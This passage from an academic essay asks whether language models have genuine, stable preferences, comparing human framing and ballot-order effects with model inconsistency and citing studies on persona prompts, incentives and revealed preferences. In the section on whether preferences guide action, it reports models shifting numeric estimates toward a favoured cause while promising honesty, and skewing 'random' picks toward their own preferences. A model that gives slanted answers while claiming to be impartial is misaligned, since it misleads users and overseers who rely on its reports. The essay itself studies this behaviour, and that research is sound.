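A model that reliably picks $10,000 over a car has a preference in the thin sense used so far. The dispute is about whether models also meet the stronger claim we make about people, that they want what they choose and didn't just pick it under one description. If the parity argument succeeds, it removes one reason for denying that models want things, but it doesn't show that they do.

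### How well the premises hold for people

The first premise rests largely on research into constructed preferences, which the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed in *The Construction of Preference* (1995). If people often form their preferences while answering, we would expect framing effects, and we would expect people sometimes to choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected.

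The second premise is true only of some answers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people answered the same political questions months apart. On several issues, their two answers were only weakly related, which suggests that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a scale from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, which tend to last, survive rewording, predict behaviour and fit with related attitudes.

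The distinction matters in practice because developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They would still say that someone who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference if the variation comes from weighing different legitimate considerations, but not if it comes from surface wording or the order of the options. Some answers from both humans and models fail this test.

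Situationism supports the first premise but casts doubt on the second. In *Moral Philosophy Meets Social Psychology* (1999), Gilbert Harman used experiments such as Milgram's to argue that there may be no such thing as character in the ordinary sense. John Doris was more moderate in *Lack of Character* (2002). He allowed that people may have narrow traits, such as honesty in exams, but doubted that many have traits that show up across very different situations. Part of his evidence was a 1920s study by Hartshorne and May, who gave schoolchildren opportunities to lie, cheat and steal. The correlation between a child's behaviour on one kind of test and on another averaged only about 0.23.

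The usual reply, which the psychologist Seymour Epstein developed in 1979, is that traits show up in averages over many situations. If two single acts correlate at r, and all acts are equally good indicators of the trait, then averages over k acts each correlate at

R = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

If the correlation between single acts is 0.23, the correlation between averages is 0.75 over ten acts and 0.88 over 25. A trait can therefore predict someone's general conduct well even though it predicts any single act poorly. Doris could answer that we often want to know what a person will do next, and an average helps only a little with that. But we can say that one child is more honest than another without being able to predict every act.

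Averaging helps models at least as much. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted an average of 94% of the choices they had left out of the fitting. Anyone who defends human traits by averaging should accept the same defence for a model's broad ranking. (Averaging doesn't remove a consistent bias, such as a lean towards the first option when the same option always comes first.)

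Someone persuaded by Harman could also use the parity argument to conclude that neither people nor models have stable preferences. People and models would still be on a par, but this would no longer support the claim that models have stable preferences.

### Option letters and ballot order

The third premise, that the shifts are similar in the respects that matter, is the most disputed. One objection is that models respond to features that give no reason to choose one option over another. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was labelled A, so its answer hardly seems to reflect a preference between the money and the car.

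But people respond to such features too, even in elections. California orders the candidates on its ballots by a randomly drawn alphabet. Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai studied the results from 1978 to 2002 in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008). In primaries, major-party candidates generally gained one to three percentage points from being listed first. In nonpartisan races the gain was about three points, while major-party candidates in general elections had no detectable gain. Order seems to matter most when voters have no party label to guide them.

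Surveys show similar effects. Krosnick and Alwin (1987) found that people who read a list of answers chose those near the top more often, especially people with less education. They suggested that many respondents stop at the first acceptable answer. When an interviewer reads the answers aloud, people tend to choose the later ones more often.

In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When the researchers asked whether position could have influenced them, virtually everyone denied it.

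The stockings also show that a response to position needn't count against having preferences. Someone choosing between identical things has to pick one somehow, and taking the nearest is as good a method as any. Position is evidence against a preference only if it overrides a real difference between the options. For GPT-4o, position did not override such a difference, since the letter stopped affecting its choice once the sum was much larger or smaller.

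Models and people aren't influenced by all the same irrelevant features. Typing errors, for example, affect some models' survey answers but have little effect on people's. This is a structural difference, but irrelevant features influence people too. The size of the influence also varies greatly between models, and the newest ones hardly respond to the order of the answers when one is clearly better. Models and people therefore differ in how strongly they respond to irrelevant features, which is a difference of degree.

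### Reversals of strong preferences

A more serious objection is that models reverse strong preferences, whereas people mostly reverse choices between nearly equal options. The effect of an option's position is fairly harmless if it is limited to such close choices.

The best evidence for a difference in kind is less convincing than it looks. GPT-3.5 called itself strongly conservative in almost every run, and strongly liberal when researchers reversed the scale. But a 99% choice rate doesn't prove a strong preference, because a model that is indifferent between the options and always breaks ties by choosing the last one would produce the same figure. The 82 models in the survival vote shifted a lot between its two texts, but the texts stated different facts. When researchers varied the value of the options, as in GPT-4o's choice between money and a car, the reversals occurred where the model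 was nearly indifferent.

People sometimes reverse strong preferences. Christensen-Szalanski (1984) asked a small group of women about anaesthesia before, during and after childbirth. Beforehand, they generally preferred to avoid it. During active labour many wanted it, and a month after the birth their preferences had shifted back. Unlike the letter that labels an option, pain is a reason to change one's mind, so this example shows only that strong preferences can depend on circumstances, not that rewording can reverse them.

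To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how strongly each person or model prefers one option to another, then count reversals on a separate set of questions. Using the same answers for both would be circular, because options whose order often reverses automatically get similar scores. The table shows what three imaginary choosers would do, with differences in value measured in units of noise, as in the preference-plus-noise model. One chooser gets the same question twice. For another, rewording the question adds two units to the value of the weaker option. The last ignores what the options are 20% of the time and takes whichever is listed first, and the researchers swap the order between the two questions.

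| Difference in value | Same question twice | Rewording adds two units | Ignores the options 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 39% | 61% | 45% |
| 2 | 21% | 50% | 33% |
| 4 | 4% | 13% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.5% | 2% | 20% |

If rewording a question adds a fixed amount of value to one option, it reverses many close choices but almost no clear ones. But if a chooser sometimes ignores the options, the reversal rate never falls below some floor, no matter how much better one option is. A high floor in models and a floor near zero in people would be good evidence for the objection. No study has yet measured how the reversal rate changes with the gap in value for people and models choosing between the same options, so the claim that models reverse strong preferences when someone just rewords the question is unproven.

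### Whose preference changes

Persona prompts do reverse strong preferences, but when a prompt turns a helpful assistant into a character who enjoys cruelty, the character may not be the same chooser as the assistant. A woman who changes her mind about pain relief during labour is the same person before and after. She remembers what she said, can leave instructions for her doctors and has to live with the result.

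People's values can also change radically, and Ajayi and colleagues point to the idea that someone whose values change this much has become, in a meaningful sense, a different person. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses related cases in *Transformative Experience* (2014), such as becoming a parent, which can change what someone cares about in ways they couldn't foresee. Dementia and religious conversion can also change what someone cares about. But these changes are rare and hard to undo, and the person keeps the same body and usually many of the same memories. A model can take on a new persona because of one sentence in its prompt and lose it when that sentence is deleted.

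The chooser could be the trained model, a single conversation or the character. If it is the character, the assistant and the cruel persona are two choosers with different preferences, and that difference doesn't make either one's preferences unstable. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) provides some support for treating characters as separate choosers. The researchers gave models 24 profiles that set priorities among their own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The models then played three games in which these aims conflicted. The models' choices broadly reflected the assigned priorities, although the weight on each aim varied between models and games.

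If the chooser is the trained model, its preferences are far less stable than any normal person's. The probe experiments showed signs of a shared mechanism behind several personas, but this doesn't tell us what the chooser is, since two people with the same kind of brain can also want different things.

This is a difference in kind, because a persona prompt can replace a model's priorities and leave open whether the chooser is still the same, and people have no ordinary equivalent. The difference makes the third premise doubtful for persona prompts. It also weakens the case against models, since a shift between personas is evidence of instability only if both personas are the same chooser. It doesn't count against parity for ordinary rewording, where the model speaks as the default assistant throughout.

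### Noticing a conflict and settling it

People can discover that they have contradicted themselves and decide what they really think. This ability might explain why we forgive their inconsistency, but evidence is mixed on whether they use it.

In *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), Kahneman and Tversky report that people were typically puzzled to learn that their answers to the two versions of the outbreak problem conflicted. Even after rereading both versions, they still wanted the sure option when the wording was about lives saved and the gamble when it was about lives lost, but they also wanted to be consistent. Kahneman and Tversky describe this as a general pattern and don't give counts.

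Later research on lotteries is more encouraging. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck let people select rules they wanted their decisions to follow, such as choosing consistently across related lotteries. When people's choices broke one of their rules, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let them make changes. Many people revised their choices to fit the rule. But these participants had endorsed the rule in advance, and people answering the outbreak problem haven't.

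Kühberger reports that the framing effect disappeared when Druckman described the sure option as both 200 people saved and 400 dead in the same question. This does not test whether people can settle a conflict between their own answers, because those participants had not given conflicting answers.

People may also fail to notice a conflict between what they chose and what they were given. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at photographs of two faces and chose the one they found more attractive. The researchers secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. Participants missed most of the swaps and often explained a choice they hadn't made.

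Models rarely get the chance to resolve their inconsistencies, because researchers usually put the two versions of a question in separate conversations, where the model can't compare its answers. A fair test would show the model both answers, ask it to settle the conflict, and then check whether its decision holds when the question is reworded.

Memory makes preferences steadier, but it isn't necessary for having them. A person can remember a decision next week, while a model normally loses it when the conversation ends, unless developers store it or train the model on it. Someone with severe amnesia can't carry a decision forward either, yet we have no trouble saying that they prefer tea to coffee.

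### Do the preferences guide action?

Wanting something normally involves acting on it. If models' measured preferences had no influence on what they do, that would be a stronger objection to calling them preferences than any amount of inconsistency.

Zhou and Ackerman ran the most direct test. Seven models wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese as entries in a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund some outcome, such as saving people of a particular nationality from terminal illness. The researchers had already measured how each model ranked these outcomes. In each of 8,400 pairs of prompts, one prompt offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking and the other an outcome from the bottom third. A panel of three language models then judged which entry in each pair was better, without seeing the outcomes.

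The table gives the results for this and three other comparisons. A win rate of 50% means the difference between the prompts had no effect.

| Compared prompts | Entry counted as winning | Average win rate | Range across the four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | High-ranked | 51.2% | 48% to 54% |
| With or without a plea for maximum effort | With the plea | 76.8% | 62% to 84% |
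| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | "World-class" | 61.2% | 54% to 74% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | Harmful | 40.5% | 30% to 47% |

The 95% confidence interval for the high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any average benefit is probably small. Larger differences in rank didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before they wrote the essays. A plea for effort did improve their work, so the models weren't already performing at their limit. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these rankings are not desires that motivate models the way similar preferences might motivate an animal.

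Alternatively, the models may have had a stronger preference for treating every request alike, as a good surgeon operates as carefully on a patient she dislikes as on a friend. But telling such a surgeon to try harder shouldn't improve her work much, whereas it improved the models' work considerably. The harmful outcomes show that a prize can affect quality in this setting, but the researchers didn't take these outcomes from the models' own rankings, so training against harmful requests may explain the effect.

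No people took the test, and incentives don't always improve human performance either. Camerer and Hogarth (1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied financial incentives and found that the most common result was no change in average performance. This doesn't show that the participants didn't want money. But incentives often did improve performance on tasks where extra effort helps, and the writing tasks were of this type. In *What Motivates Effort?* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope had online workers repeatedly press two keys. People worked harder when their score earned money for charity than when it earned nothing, but multiplying the donation by ten made little further difference. They seem to have cared about helping but not much about the size of the donation.

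In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five models ranked 72 entities that could receive donations, then asked the models for other kinds of help involving the same entities. The connection between the models' rankings and their behavior was stronger in some tasks than in others.

- When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, the models' advice matched their rankings closely, with correlations from 0.94 to 0.98.
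- The models refused to give such advice more often when it involved entities they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.
- When correct answers to reading questions would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred. One showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship.
- On longer tasks that required the model to act as an agent, preferences made no detectable difference.

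The donation advice is the least surprising result, because asking which charity a model prefers is nearly the same as asking which one it would recommend. The refusals are better evidence, since nobody told the models to be less helpful about entities they ranked low. The accuracy results are broadly consistent with Zhou and Ackerman's finding that a model's rankings have little effect on how well the model works.

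Preferences can nevertheless bias an answer when the answer determines what happens. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain number or, in other versions, below it. Most models' estimates shifted in the direction that would help the good cause. In one example, the cause would benefit from an estimate below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started its working at 54 million, then moved to 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly promising an honest estimate. The shoppers were similarly wrong about themselves when they denied that position had influenced their choice of stockings.

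The giraffe result may not come from a model's own values. In its reasoning, one Qwen model guessed that the user wanted the money to go to the good cause, so the bias could be an attempt to please the user. Another test avoids this problem. Betley and colleagues asked models which leisure activities they preferred, then separately asked them to pick at random between two activities for an undecided user. For the GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models, the supposedly random picks favoured the activities they had said they preferred. An exploratory experiment also found that models put more effort into money transfers to recipients they favoured, which conflicts with the results for writing quality.

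These results concern fairly specific preferences. A preference measured in one situation may also fail to predict choices in another because the situations call for different skills. In the games that Abels and colleagues used, a selfish-looking move could come from caring little about others, planning only one step ahead or guessing wrongly about the other player, so the researchers estimated preferences and decision-making habits together. Preferences measured by standard questionnaires and allocation tasks did not consistently predict play, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game still predicted choices in the others to some extent.

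In medical decisions, too, a model's choices are more informative than its reports. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, had four models diagnose patients or defer the decision. They asked each model how it weighed a missed illness against a false alarm, and also inferred these weights from its decisions. The inferred weights matched 61% to 82% of the decisions, compared with 24% to 60% for the reported weights. Part of this gap arises because the researchers fitted the inferred weights to the same decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time, which makes their decisions easy to match.

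In people, too, attitudes often fail to predict action. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) found that people's generosity and cooperation in laboratory games poorly explained their behaviour in the field. In a meta-analysis of 47 experiments, Webb and Sheeran (2006) found that treatments that changed people's intentions also changed their behaviour, but by less on average (d = 0.36, compared with d = 0.66 for intentions).

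There is comparable evidence that models' preferences affect their advice, refusals and some biased answers, but little evidence that they affect the quality of their work. This is the most important difference so far, because we would expect a person who badly wanted an outcome to work harder for it, at least sometimes. It is not yet a clear difference in kind, since no one has tested people and models with the same tasks and prizes. Zhou and Ackerman also note that they did not test the latest frontier models.

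### When differences of degree add up

Differences of degree between people and language models can add up to a difference in kind, even if there is no single feature that people have and models lack. Dialects, for example, can drift apart until their speakers no longer understand each other, though no single change made them separate languages. Similarly, if a model's apparent preferences shift further than a person's, have more triggers and affect its actions less, these differences together could mean that the model has nothing that deserves to be called a preference.

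One could measure this by how much a chooser's behaviour depends on the options themselves and how much on their wording. One chooser might pick the better of two options every time, while another does so 80% of the time and otherwise goes by the wording. As the wording gains influence, knowing the options becomes less useful for predicting the choice. When it no longer helps at all, the chooser has no preference between those options and is only responding to the wording. Ghafouri and colleagues' scale for people likewise ends with answers that have no opinion behind them.

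By this measure, current models are well short of the extreme. Their fitted utilities predict most new choices, and hardly any small change of format would make them prefer an asteroid impact to a kayak. But the measure has to include close choices as well as easy ones, because almost any chooser would pass a test made up only of easy choices.

We also shouldn't add up the differences between humans and models unless they are independent. A model's large response to option letters and its high reversal rate in close choices may both come from weak preferences between those options. Counting them as two defects would exaggerate the case against models.

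A large choice gap also doesn't show by itself whether the difference is one of degree or of kind. Lowering the temperature can widen a model's gap to nearly 100 points without changing how it values the options. The model's gap can therefore be much larger than a person's even if the wording changes the model's and the person's valuations equally.

### Shifts that are no defect

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational, whereas the discussion so far has treated every shift as a failure, forgivable or not. In his main example, as Kühberger describes it, the Greek king Agamemnon must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. He can see the act as following Artemis's will or as murdering his daughter. Each description brings out a different reason, and both reasons are real. Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value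 the act differently under the two descriptions, even while knowing that they describe the same act.

If he is right, rationality doesn't always require description invariance, and a perfectly consistent Agamemnon might have overlooked something important. Kühberger objects that the argument is hard to extend to descriptions such as a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of failure. Neither description gives a reason that the other leaves out. One could also reply that Agamemnon eventually has to act, and should then weigh both reasons together instead of following whichever description came last.

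Bermúdez's view could excuse a model that changes its answer when a new description brings out a different moral consideration. It can't excuse a model that changes its answer because of option letters, or voters who favour the first name on the ballot, because those shifts don't respond to reasons. People and models both show both kinds of shift. Agamemnon, however, has both descriptions in mind at once, which complicates the comparison. A model that meets each description in a separate conversation is more like two people who have each heard only one. The same is true of the two groups in an ordinary framing experiment.

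### Why people get the benefit of the doubt

Thirsty people look for water, pay for it and complain when they can't get it. We infer that they want water from this behaviour, not from consistent survey answers. Dogs want food too, though we can't ask them the same question in different words to see if their answers change. So when someone gives conflicting answers about programmes to fight an imaginary epidemic, we have reason to doubt that they had a settled view about those programmes, but not that they want things at all.

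Consistency can't be the reason people earn this trust, because a fairly early model was more consistent than they were in some tasks. According to *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than human participants did. Few people took this as proof that ChatGPT wanted things more than they did. Ajayi and colleagues note a related complaint among philosophers, that a utility function is too easy to fit to a fixed set of choices for the fit to mean much. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues also warn that studies of models' values rely heavily on forced choices between two options, which don't isolate genuine preferences.

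To use invented numbers, suppose instability is five times as likely in a chooser that wants nothing as in one that wants things. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that people want things will still be 99.5% sure after reading about framing effects. Someone who gives a model a 30% chance of wanting things will lower it to about 8% after seeing the same instability there. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but it lowers confidence much less for people because we already have so much other evidence that they want things.

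The parity argument is therefore right that instability alone doesn't show that models lack preferences. Instability can still be evidence that a model lacks them, and we can reasonably give it more weight where other evidence is thin. But none of the five proposed differences justifies a general rule that inconsistency counts against models and not against people. The difference in personal continuity affects how we should count choosers, and the results on effort bear directly on whether models want what they choose, but neither makes a given inconsistency worse in a model than in a person.

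Someone can have preferences without giving answers consistent enough to rely on. We accept that a judge has values even if the order of the day's cases affects her sentences, but we still want her sentences to be consistent. There may be good reason to demand more consistency from a model than from a person, because one model can answer the same question for millions of users. Some mistakes cancel out when many people err in different directions, but if a widely used model's answer shifts with the wording, it shifts the same way for everyone who uses that wording.
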